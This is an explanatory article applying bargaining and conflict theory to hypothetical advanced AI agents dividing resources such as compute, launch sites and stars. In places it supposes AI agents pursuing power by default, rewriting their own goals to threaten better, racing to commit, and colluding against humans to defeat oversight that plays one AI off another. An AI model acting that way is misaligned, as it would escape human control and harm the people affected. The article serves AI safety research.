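# How several advanced AI agents might bargain over territory, deter one another and divide it

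## What situation do these models describe?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who want the same thing and must either agree on how to divide it or fall back on something worse. Political scientists have used it since the 1980s to study war, where the fallback is a fight. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied the same models to a hypothetical situation in which several powerful AI agents want the same resources and none can command the rest. An *agent* here is an AI system, or a group of copies acting as one, that pursues its own goals and can make and break agreements. A *region* is any stock of resources that more than one agent wants, from a power grid to a group of stars.

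*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a simple version of this situation. Two actors bargain over a territory. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and they go to war. The article suggests picturing the actors as AI systems and the territory as the resources of space.

No authority stands above the two. Political scientists call this anarchy, meaning only that nobody can credibly threaten to punish whoever uses force. It holds between states today, but not inside them, where governments enforce contracts and protect property. Distance could make it worse. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a scenario in which an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, and the neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response.

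These models assume that several agents of comparable strength exist side by side, which *The Polarity Problem* calls a "multipolar" outcome. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that most discussion until recently assumed instead that one system would end up controlling everything.

### What territory is to an AI agent

A state's territory is mostly land and the people on it, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is whatever it runs on or can build with. Computing hardware matters most because the agent can't run without it, and hardware needs energy. The agent can turn matter into more hardware and power plants. A launch site is valuable mainly because it gives access to everything off the planet. A star system offers far more energy and matter than Earth.

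Matter counts as territory mainly because self-replicating industry could use it up quickly. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives the example of Mercury. To take the planet apart, a starting colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, or about 46 doublings, which would take roughly four years at one doubling a month. The commenter assumes the monthly doubling and sets aside constraints such as getting rid of the heat. Still, if the numbers are anything like these, two agents could quarrel over a planet within a few years.

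Agents with quite different final goals may still want the same planet. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some things are useful for almost any goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of an agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi. Such an agent would still have a reason to acquire physical resources without limit, because more resources yield more digits. An agent that wants to build telescopes would want the same star as the first agent, even though their goals do not otherwise conflict.

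How far this reasoning goes is contested. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) made the idea precise by asking whether an agent would more likely than not pursue power if its goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. He found at least some truth in the claim. But he also proved that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. For example, whether a launch site gives an agent more power than a data centre depends on what the agent wants to do. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

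Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He separates the claim that a resource would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

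Bargaining models need a much weaker assumption than that thesis, namely that two agents each prefer more of some region to less of it. This seems safe to assume for at least some pairs of agents and some regions. The agents can have scruples, which can be modeled as a higher cost of fighting. They also don't have to be enemies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. For example, two agents dividing a star want different shares, but both would rather not blow it up.

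### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a *game* consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do at every point where it may have to choose. A payoff is a number expressing how much a player values an outcome, whether for selfish reasons or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes cooperative games, where players can make binding agreements beforehand, from non-cooperative games, where nothing enforces a player's choice. A world without an authority to enforce agreements calls for a non-cooperative game.

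A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the standard example, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets a payoff of 2. A hunter who chooses a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, since a hunter who switched to the stag alone would drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is therefore stable but may be bad for everyone, and when a game has several, we can't predict which one the players will reach from the definition alone.

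### The example: a region worth 100

Suppose a region is worth 100 to agent A and also to agent B. If they fight, A wins the whole region with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4. The fight costs each of them 10, win or lose. An agent's *fighting value* is what it expects to get from a fight after subtracting the fight's cost to it:

- for A, 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50;
- for B, 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

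The two values add up to 80. The fight destroys the remaining 20, which leaves room for divisions that both agents prefer to fighting (the *bargaining range*).

The set-up comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. In his example, two parties with even odds can fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each, so fighting is worth $30 to either. His cost term measures losses relative to the stakes, so even a little damage can matter a lot when the stakes are low. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a region worth 100 and would suffer damage of 10, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, or 50 per cent of the prize. If the region were worth only 50, the same fight would be worth 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, or 40 per cent of the prize.

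The numbers also rest on several simplifying assumptions. There is only one fight, and the winner takes everything. Both agents give A a 0.6 probability of winning, although independently trained systems might well start from different beliefs. Each agent values a share in proportion to the share's size.

A *threat* is an announcement that one will harm another party if it does something, usually at some loss to oneself. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains that a successful threat, unlike a successful promise, is never carried out, so the threatener avoids that loss as long as the threat works. The difficulty is getting the other party to believe it. Suppose B announces that it will fight for anything less than 40, and A offers 35. Fighting is worth only 30 to B, so B would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, and A knows this. A threat is *credible* if the threatener would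 still choose to carry it out when the time comes, or can no longer avoid doing so. B's threat therefore fails unless B has made itself unable to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that many territories are not worth a war, which is why a threat to fight over one can easily sound like a bluff.

*Discounting* means counting a later payoff for less than the same payoff now. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 treats 100 next year as worth 90 today, and 100 in ten years as worth about 35. If the fight in the example takes ten years to win and the cost of 10 is due at the start, A's fighting value falls from 50 to about 11. With a factor of 0.99 it falls only to about 44, so patience can affect the value of fighting more than the odds of winning do.

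*Risk aversion* is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average. Fearon's test is whether a party prefers half of what is at issue to a fifty-fifty chance of all or nothing. Suppose A is risk-averse, and its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share. Ignoring any losses from fighting, a 60 per cent chance of the whole region is then worth only as much to A as a certain 36 per cent of it. Fearon thought it plausible to assume that states are risk-averse or risk-neutral, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. That reason does not necessarily apply to AI agents. An agent whose project requires the entire region, and gets nothing from half of it, would prefer the gamble.

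### How AI agents may differ from states

Fearon models each state as a single rational decision-maker. He conceded in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on his list of causes of war and likewise models advanced AI systems as maximizers of expected utility, which choose whatever gives the best average result by their own scale of value. AI agents may differ from states in at least five ways, each of which would affect a particular assumption of these models.

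- They can make copies of themselves. The models take the number of players as fixed and treat defeat as the loss of everything at stake. With copies it may be unclear whether five systems are one player or five, and an agent that loses every machine in a region may carry on elsewhere.
- Other agents may be able to inspect their code. This touches the assumption that each side's strength and intentions are private, and also the assumption that nobody can make a binding promise. It may touch a third as well. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own goals, if others could partly observe them, in order to bargain, promise, threaten or resist blackmail better. Standard models fix the payoffs before play begins.
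- They can grow very fast. The example holds A's chance of winning at 0.6 for as long as anyone cares to talk. If B's industry doubles every month, 0.6 is a figure for this month only. Rapid shifts in relative power are central to Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which traces preventive war and pre-emptive attack to a common mechanism.
- They may plan over very long periods, which touches the discount factor. Forethought imagines a trade between Earth and the Andromeda galaxy in which word of cheating takes 2 million years to arrive. At that range even a discount of one part in a million per year shrinks a payoff to about 14 per cent of its size. Long horizons are not a given, however. Tarsney notes that reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, characteristically has the agent maximize a discounted sum of rewards.
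- They may not be single-minded. This touches the assumption that one consistent scale of value governs everything an agent does. Thorstad stresses that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest to one of them, and he adds that AI agents may not be well described as optimizers at all. Tarsney adopts the assumption of expected-utility maximization while calling it a substantive one, and he doubts the usual argument that sufficiently optimized agents must satisfy it.

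The last difference is one of degree. States have factions, ministries and elections, and the theory ignores those too.

### Fighting, expanding, and the people already there

Someone who asks whether powerful AI agents would be peaceful may be asking whether they would attack each other, whether they would expand into a region that nobody holds, or what would happen to weaker parties living in the places they want. The answer to one of these questions can be good even if the answer to another is terrible.

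Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal took less than 15 months to settle their rival claims with a treaty that drew a line dividing the non-Christian world between them, even though they had no maps of the new lands and there was no consensus that Columbus had found a new continent. The treaty succeeded as a bargain between the two crowns, and both then expanded, but it did nothing to protect the inhabitants of the Americas, who had no part in the negotiation.

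Agents can also leave each other alone but still race for unclaimed territory. Forethought describes a universe in which defence is much easier than attack, so the inhabitants of each star or galaxy govern themselves without much fear of conquest. They might nonetheless burn large amounts of energy to push probes ever closer to the speed of light, because whoever arrives first keeps what they find. Conversely, a region could stay empty and peaceful because each agent threatens to fight any other that enters it.

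Powerful agents may fight each other even if they care about weaker parties. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to total nuclear war though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers the reverse case, in which AI systems don't care about humans but get along with each other. It challenges the proposal that people might stay safe by playing several AI systems off against one another, since the systems might cooperate at human expense.

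The A and B example is only about whether the two agents fight. If a million people live in the region, the 50 and the 30 don't include their losses unless one of the agents cares about those people.

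## Why would they divide a region instead of fighting, and in what shares?

Agents that agree on a division avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon turned this observation into a short proof. Two agents, A and B, can fight over a whole region worth 1. A wins with probability p, and A loses an amount c by fighting while B loses an amount d. A therefore expects p − c from a fight and prefers any larger share. B expects 1 − p − d, so B prefers a deal as long as A's share is below p + d. Since c and d are both positive, p − c is always less than p + d, and both agents prefer any division that gives A a share between these two values to fighting.

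In the example of A and B, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A will accept any share above 50, and B will let A have anything less than 70. The bargaining range runs from 50 to 70, and its width of 20 equals the total cost of the fight. A's strength affects only where the range lies. If A's chance of winning were 90 per cent, the range would run from 80 to 100, and B would get at most 20 even without a fight.

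If nobody is using the region yet, both agents would rather fight than leave it idle, but they would both like a deal such as a 60–40 split even better. Fearon objects that a common informal explanation of war, in which each side expects to gain more than it loses, leaves out such deals. He makes a similar complaint about explanations based on anarchy. Without an authority, nobody will stop the agents from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would fight instead of making a deal they both prefer. His own explanations, private information and commitment problems, are reasons why parties may fail to reach a deal that exists.

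The proof also assumes that the agents can cut the region anywhere. Computing time and energy are easy to divide, but half a launch site may be useless. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often a serious obstacle, because one party can compensate the other with something else, or they can draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. He suspects that domestic politics is usually the reason when states can't split something. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and nationalism later made this harder. AI agents might find such deals as easy as the princes did, unless they answer to people who object.

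A lottery can help even agents that like to gamble, a case the proof excludes. Suppose A and B each need the whole region and get nothing from a part of it. A 60–40 split is then worthless to both, while a fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. They could instead draw lots for the whole region, with a 60 per cent chance for A. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because each has the same chance of winning as in a fight but avoids the damage. This works only if the loser accepts the result.

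### Splitting the gain equally

Both agents prefer every division in the range to a fight, so wanting to avoid a fight doesn't determine the exact share. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists for years tended to attribute the share to "bargaining ability", which they left vague. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate the share from the parties' preferences and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

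Nash required that a solution leave no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off, and that it treat parties in identical positions identically. He also required that it not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction, and that it stay the same if we remove options the parties would not have chosen. He proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

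If the agents will fight unless they agree, A gains x − 50 from a share of x, and B gains 70 − x. The product of these gains is highest at x = 60, where it is 100, compared with 75 at x = 55 or x = 65. So A gets 60 and B gets 40, and each gets 10 more than it would expect from a fight. A's share equals its chance of winning here only because the fight costs both agents the same. If it cost B 20 instead of 10, fighting would be worth 20 to B, and A would get 65.

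Nash also described a game that leads to this result. Both parties make one final demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get the disagreement point. Any two demands that add up to 100 and beat fighting form an equilibrium, so the game alone does little to determine the shares. Nash showed that a little shared uncertainty about how much there is to divide removes most of the ambiguity. A greedier demand then carries a higher risk of a fight, and as the uncertainty shrinks, any equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches his solution. The game might suit AI agents that can bind themselves to a demand, but it also has equilibria in which both demand too much and fight.

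### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game closer to ordinary haggling. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. They take turns until someone accepts. Neither can bind itself to a final offer, and both discount later payoffs. Rubinstein looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which every threat is credible.

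Suppose agents A and B both have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, and A proposes a division in which it gets a share x. If B refuses, B becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. So A has to offer B 0.9x and keeps 1 − 0.9x. Since A's share is x, x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent. B accepts at once because it would gain nothing by waiting. With a factor of 0.99 the proposer gets about 50.3 per cent, and as the delay between offers approaches zero, each agent's share approaches half. AI agents could presumably exchange offers in fractions of a second, so going first should hardly matter to them.

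Now suppose that either agent can also break off the talks and attack after refusing an offer. A, the stronger of the two, can credibly threaten to attack only if attacking would get it more than further bargaining would. Bargaining already gets A half, so the threat adds nothing, and A ends up with 50, the bottom of the range. This follows the *outside-option principle*, associated with Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), which says that the option to leave the talks only sets a minimum for an agent's share.

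The two methods give these shares to A when a fight costs each agent 10:

| A's chance of winning | Bargaining range | Nash's solution, with fighting as the disagreement point | Alternating offers, with fighting as an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20–40 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 40–60 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 50–70 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 70–90 | 80 | 70 |

When A's chance of winning is 80 per cent, fighting is worth 70 to it, so B has to offer 70 but no more, and B keeps the whole saving from avoiding the fight. When A's chance is only 30 per cent, B must get 60, which is what fighting is worth to it, and A keeps the rest. With alternating offers, A gains nothing by raising its chance from 40 to 60 per cent, whereas under Nash's solution every extra percentage point in its chance of winning gets A another point of territory.

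### What happens during a deadlock

The answers of 60 and 50 are both Nash solutions, but they rest on different assumptions about a deadlock. The answer of 50 comes from alternating offers, where the region lies idle until an agent chooses to attack, and the agents settle because they dislike waiting. Endless talks with nobody using the region are worth nothing to either agent, so the disagreement point is zero for both and they split the region evenly. To get 60, we have to assume that a deadlock can turn into a fight neither agent chose, for example because an incident between their machines gets out of hand. The disagreement point is then 50 for A and 30 for B.

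A real negotiation could involve both impatience and the risk of an accident. For two equally patient agents in this case, Binmore and colleagues calculate the disagreement point by multiplying the fighting values by r/(r + i), where r is the yearly risk that the talks collapse into a fight and i is the yearly discount rate. If both rates are 5 per cent, this halves the fighting values to 25 for A and 15 for B. An equal split of the remaining 60 then brings A to 55. For very patient agents, i is close to zero, so even a small risk of accidental war pushes A's share towards 60. Relative strength may therefore matter more between AI agents that plan over very long periods than between impatient ones.

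The agents may already occupy the region and keep using it while they bargain. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) models this situation by adding the option of force to Rubinstein's game. Suppose A holds 30 and B holds 70, but A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30. A is "dissatisfied" in Powell's sense because it expects more from fighting than it already holds, so B has to give it 20 to keep the peace. Without the threat of force, B would have no reason to give anything up. The agents can't both be dissatisfied, because they hold 100 between them and expect a total of only 80 from fighting. If A held 55 and B held 45, neither would gain by fighting and nothing would change hands.

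In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) report that the outside-option principle predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional method, which treats outside options as the disagreement point. But the principle assumes that an agent must listen to an offer before it leaves, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. An AI agent planning a surprise attack would not have to wait for that offer. If A could attack as soon as B turned down A's own offer, A could present that offer as final, and the game would have some equilibria in which B believes the threat and others in which B ignores it.

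Very patient agents might also struggle to settle on a division if the region can be divided only into whole pieces. If two players can split a dollar only into whole cents and share a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium of Rubinstein's game. The same could happen if A and B were dividing 100 identical data centres. The game has a single equilibrium division only if one round of delay matters more to them than the smallest piece of the region.

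### Impatience, caution and threats

An impatient agent gets less. When offers follow each other quickly, A's share in Rubinstein's game is B's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If A discounts at 4 per cent a year and B at 5 per cent, A gets five ninths of the region, or about 56 per cent. If A discounts at 2 per cent and B at 1 per cent, A's share would be only a third, but A would rather fight than accept less than 50 per cent. B therefore has to offer 50 per cent, so the option to fight limits how much A can lose through impatience.

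The shares are more lopsided if each round of talks costs the agents a fixed amount, such as the power bill for idle machines. Rubinstein found that when neither party can leave the talks, the one with the lower cost per round gets all or nearly all of the prize, even if the costs differ only slightly.

Risk aversion also lowers an agent's share if a deadlock may end in war. Suppose, as before, that A's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, and that fighting takes away a tenth of the satisfaction A would get from the whole region. A fight is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of that satisfaction. A would be equally satisfied with a guaranteed quarter of the region, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. A deal becomes easier to find because the bargaining range for A's share grows from 50–70% to 25–70%, but Nash's solution now gives A only about 46% instead of 60%. An agent that can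 visibly rewrite its own goals might therefore gain by making itself less cautious. When the deals themselves are gambles, risk aversion can instead raise an agent's share.

A could also try to make a fight worse for B. Suppose A builds a weapon that would lower B's fighting value by 10, to 20, and A's by 4, to 46. Nash's solution then gives A 63 instead of 60, even though the weapon makes war worse for both. With alternating offers, A would still get 50, because neither agent would do better by fighting.

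Nash studied this problem with a game in which each party first chooses a threat, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. Binmore and colleagues caution that his conclusions hold only if the threats are binding commitments. A's threat to use its weapon might not be binding, since A would lose 4 by using it and B knows this.

### Peace can still be wasteful

Agents can raise their chance of winning a fight by arming, and they may arm even if they never intend to fight, because a stronger agent can get a better deal. Economists study this with *contest models*, which relate each side's spending on arms to its chance of winning. In the most common formula, from Gordon Tullock, if A spends a and B spends b, A's chance of winning is a/(a + b). The same fraction can represent A's share in a peaceful division.

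*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes two identical agents that want the same resource. If the region is worth 100 and agents A and B spend a and b on arms, A ends up with 100a/(a + b) − a. A keeps arming until one more unit of arms gains it only one more unit of territory. The gain from an extra unit is 100b/(a + b)², which equals 25/a when both spend the same, so each stops at 25. They divide the region evenly without fighting, but each has only 25 left after paying for its arms, so half of the region's value is lost.

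If A and B each spent only 5, each would be left with 45. But if B spends 5, A does best by spending about 17. A then gets 78 per cent of the region and is left with about 60. Complete disarmament is also unstable under Tullock's formula, because even the smallest force wins the whole region against an unarmed opponent.

The amount they waste depends on how arms translate into victory. A common version of the formula raises a and b to a power m, and each agent then spends 25 × m. If m is 0.5, they lose a quarter of the region instead of half. Luck matters less when m is higher, so if AI agents made fewer blunders in battle than human armies do, we would have reason to expect them to arm more heavily. An advantage for the defender reduces spending. If A holds the region and would win 80 per cent of the time against an equal force, each agent spends 16 instead of 25.

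The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a formula in which the odds depend on the difference between the two forces, not their ratio as in Tullock's. A force of 10 against 5 has the same odds as 100 against 95, whereas under Tullock's formula it has the same odds as 100 against 50. Under Hirshleifer's formula, an unarmed agent has some chance against an armed one, and if arms are weak enough, neither agent gains by arming first. If arms are more effective, there may be no equilibrium in which each agent settles on a definite budget. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any of these formulas, so the loss of half the region is only an illustration.

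As Skaperdas (2006) points out in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, the agents' rule for dividing the region also affects how much they arm. Under Nash's solution with equal costs of fighting, A's share equals its chance of winning, so both agents have the same reason to arm as in the contest and spend 25 each. With alternating offers, A could cut its spending from 25 to 17 and still get half the region, even though its chance of winning would fall to about 40 per cent.

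In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) compared several bargaining rules for parties in identical positions. They found that the equal-sacrifice rule, under which each party gives up the same amount relative to the best it could have hoped for, produces the least waste and gives threats the least influence over the outcome. They concluded that norms against making threats can do real good. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to parties that can also trade with each other. If the gains from trade are large, at least one of the rules allows peace without any arms, while Nash's solution always leads to some arming. AI agents might avoid much of this waste by agreeing on a rule before they arm, if they could trust each other to keep to it.

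### When the stakes dwarf the damage

In the example, the two agents lose a fifth of the prize between them if they fight. In 2021, people discussing AI risk online debated whether superintelligent AI systems fighting on Earth would have nearly that much to lose. One side argued that they wouldn't, because the systems might not care about anything on Earth and could launch back-ups of themselves into space. The winner would then use the resources of space, which are vast compared with anything a war on Earth could destroy.

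Suppose the region is worth 1,000,000 and a fight still costs each agent 10. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 599,990 to A and 399,990 to B, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 599,990 to 600,010. The range is still 20 wide, but that is now 0.002 per cent of the region's value instead of 20 per cent. Both agents would still rather split the region 600,000 to 400,000 than fight. The odds of winning would almost entirely determine the shares, leaving little to bargain over, since Nash's solution gives A 600,000 and alternating offers give it 599,990.

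Small damage from fighting doesn't imply that the stronger system would attack if both knew who would win, contrary to what the same side argued. In the earlier example of a region worth 100, if A is certain to win, a fight is worth 90 to A and −10 to B. B would rather give up the whole region than fight, and A would rather accept 95 than get 90 by fighting.

Someone on the other side replied that uncertainty about the winner would keep the peace. In the example given, war brings a 70 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 30 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of everything, while peace guarantees keeping 60 per cent. A risk-neutral agent would choose war, because it would keep 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3 per cent on average. An agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what it has would value the same war at only 53 per cent and choose peace. So uncertainty discourages risk-averse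 agents from fighting, whatever the size of the region. If A had these square-root preferences and B were risk-neutral, the range would run from 36 to 60 per cent of the region even if fighting wasted nothing.

The damage may also grow with the stakes. If a war delays use of the region by a year, agents with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 lose 1 per cent of its value, or 10,000, and the range becomes about 10,000 wide. Even the side that dismissed damage on Earth granted that two systems that already controlled large parts of the universe might have enough to lose to be wary of war. The loser might also manage to send out a few probes to tell anyone they met about the attack, which could permanently harm the winner's relations with others.

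Spending on arms would grow with the stakes as well. By Tullock's formula, each agent would want to spend 250,000 on arms to contest a region worth 1,000,000. Agents with only Earth's resources might own far less than 250,000, and would then put everything they could into arms.

When the range is this narrow, even a small disagreement about the odds can prevent a deal. If A puts its chance of winning at 60.1 per cent and B puts A's chance at 60 per cent, A will insist on at least 600,990 and B will offer at most 600,010.

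## Why might very capable agents still fail to agree?

In an online discussion of AI systems that modify themselves, one participant argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. Fighting wastes resources, so two agents that agree on each side's chance of winning can divide the region in proportion to those chances instead of fighting. On this view, if they fight anyway, at least one of them must have held false beliefs that harmed it. The participant granted that agents can fake messages, but expected superintelligent systems to find a way around this because both would benefit.

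Another participant answered with Fearon's two explanations of war, private information and commitment problems. Either can prevent a deal even if nobody makes a mistake. The optimist had assumed that a rational agent can bind itself to a promise, which rules out many commitment problems. But agents can still have private information, and the ability to make binding promises can cause problems of its own.

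### When only one side knows how strong it is

Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning is 0.6 (weak) or 0.8 (strong), but B doesn't. The region is worth 100 and each agent loses 10 in a fight, whoever wins, so fighting is worth 50 to a weak A and 70 to a strong A. B makes one final offer. If B offers 70, A accepts either way and B keeps 30. If B offers 50, a weak A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A fights, and B can then expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10.

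Suppose B believes A is strong with probability q. The low offer is then worth 50(1 − q) + 10q = 50 − 40q to B, which is more than 30 when q is below one half. If q is 0.3, B expects 38 from the low offer, so it offers 50 and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war.

B's estimate of 0.3 may be reasonable given what it knows, so the war does not show that anyone reasoned badly. A strong A can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak A would gain 20 if B believed the same announcement. If B could raise its offer later, a strong A might show its strength by holding out, but the region would lie idle in the meantime and a weak A might hold out too.

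B has more reason to gamble on a low offer when the region is worth more. In the example, the low offer gains B 20 if A is weak and loses B 20 if A is strong, and that loss equals what the two agents together lose by fighting. If the region is worth 1,000,000 and each agent still loses 10 by fighting, B gains 200,000 if A is weak and loses 20 if A is strong. B would then risk war unless it was more than 99.99 per cent sure that A was strong.

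In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that failures of information are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and humanity, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people struggle to interpret how the systems work, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyse information very differently. Untested weapons would also make it hard for two AI agents to judge their odds against each other. But agents with similar training might at least draw similar conclusions from the same evidence.

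Even agents that share all their evidence can disagree if they started from different beliefs. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that in machine learning these starting beliefs (priors) could depend on a network's random initial settings or the opponents it met in training. No fixed division can satisfy both agents if the gap between their estimates of A's chance of winning is larger than the share of the region that a fight would destroy. That share is 20 per cent here, so talks would fail if A put its chance at 0.85 and B put it at 0.6.

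### Checking A's strength

The optimist in the online discussion replied to the problem of private information that the agents could agree on a procedure for checking A's strength, and B could promise beforehand to give A a larger share if the check shows that A is strong. In the example, B would promise 70 if A is strong and 50 otherwise. B then avoids war and expects 50 − 20q, which is 44 when q is 0.3, compared with 38 from the gamble. A strong A gets only as much as it would from fighting, so B might add a little to make the check worthwhile for A.

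But the check may destroy the advantage it reveals. Suppose A is strong because it has found a flaw in B's defences. Once B learns of the flaw, B can repair it, and A's fighting value drops from 70 to 50. A therefore has to be sure that B can't take back its promise. Even if A only asks for a check, B learns that there is something to look for. A sceptic in the discussion raised a worse case, in which A's secret advantage is a way of cheating on promises like these.

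Suppose half of all strong agents refuse the check for such reasons, and every weak agent refuses it too. If B starts with q = 0.3, a refusal lowers q to about 0.18, so B offers 50 and the strong agents that refused go to war. The procedure reduces the risk of war from 30 to 15 per cent. An inspector that both sides trusted could do better by telling B only whether A was strong. Another participant doubted that this would be simple, since the two sides might have to hand control of all their relevant resources to a neutral system before they could begin to bargain.

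### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result about bargaining with private information. One party owns an item, another might buy it, and each knows only its own value for it. The possible values of buyer and seller overlap, and every value in each range has some chance of occurring. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can then meet all four of these requirements:

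- the item always ends up with whoever values it more;
- each party expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out;
- neither can gain by misreporting its value if the other is honest;
- no outsider has to put in money.

Suppose A owns a launch site. A and B each value it at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own value. Under the best possible procedure, a sale takes place only if B values the site at least 25 more than A does. About 44 per cent of mutually beneficial sales do not happen, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the agents lose only about 16 per cent of the total gains from trade. Greater intelligence would not help, because this result already assumes that both agents reason perfectly.

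The theorem doesn't imply that A and B must sometimes fight. In the example with a weak or strong A, B could always avoid a fight by offering 70, but it risks one by offering less because it expects to gain more. When a sale of the launch site falls through, both agents may keep what they had. The theorem also assumes that neither party can verify the other's value, so it wouldn't apply if they had a reliable check. And it concerns an item that one side owns outright. Later work showed that two parties who each own half can reach the efficient result.

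### Resources that nobody can split

A launch site also poses a problem because it can't be divided. A and B could draw lots for a site worth 100 to each of them, but suppose B loses the draw and A's chance of winning a fight is 0.6. B now has nothing, while fighting is still worth 30 to it after subtracting its expected losses from the fight. B will attack unless A can secure the site quickly or B has bound itself to accept the result.

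A side payment avoids this temptation. A takes the site and gives B computing time worth 40, which leaves A with 60 and B with 40. Both get more than they would from a fight, so neither wants to reopen the matter. The arrangement only works if A owns something else that B values. If A provides the computing time in instalments, it may stop once it has grown stronger, so indivisibility can make an agreement depend more on trust. When the agents don't know how much the site is worth to each other, they face the same obstacles as the buyer and seller in the theorem.

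### Demands that don't fit together

An agent that can bind itself to a demand may get more than one that can't. Return to the case where both agents know that A wins with probability 0.6. A fight is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and suppose they would settle on 60–40 if neither bound itself to anything. If A binds itself to demanding 70, B can do no better than accept the remaining 30. If B binds itself to demanding 50, A can do no better than accept 50. But if both do so, their demands add up to 120 and they fight. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

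| | B waits | B binds itself to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| A binds itself to 70 | 70, 30 | 50, 30 (war) |

Neither agent does worse by binding itself to a demand than by waiting, whatever the other does. If B waits, A gains 10 by binding itself, and if B has already bound itself, A gets 50 whether it binds itself or waits. The same is true for B, so both may bind themselves and end up in a war that leaves each 10 worse off than if both had waited.

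The order of commitments matters more when the demands are more modest. If A would demand 65 and B would demand 45, an agent that sees the other's commitment in time should give in. A would then get 55, and B would get 35, instead of the 50 and 30 they would get if neither gave in. But the agent may not see the commitment in time. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying the other's actions takes a while, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

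In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes how such situations can turn into a race to commit first. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. These agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will usually give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first can control much of what the other does. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier.

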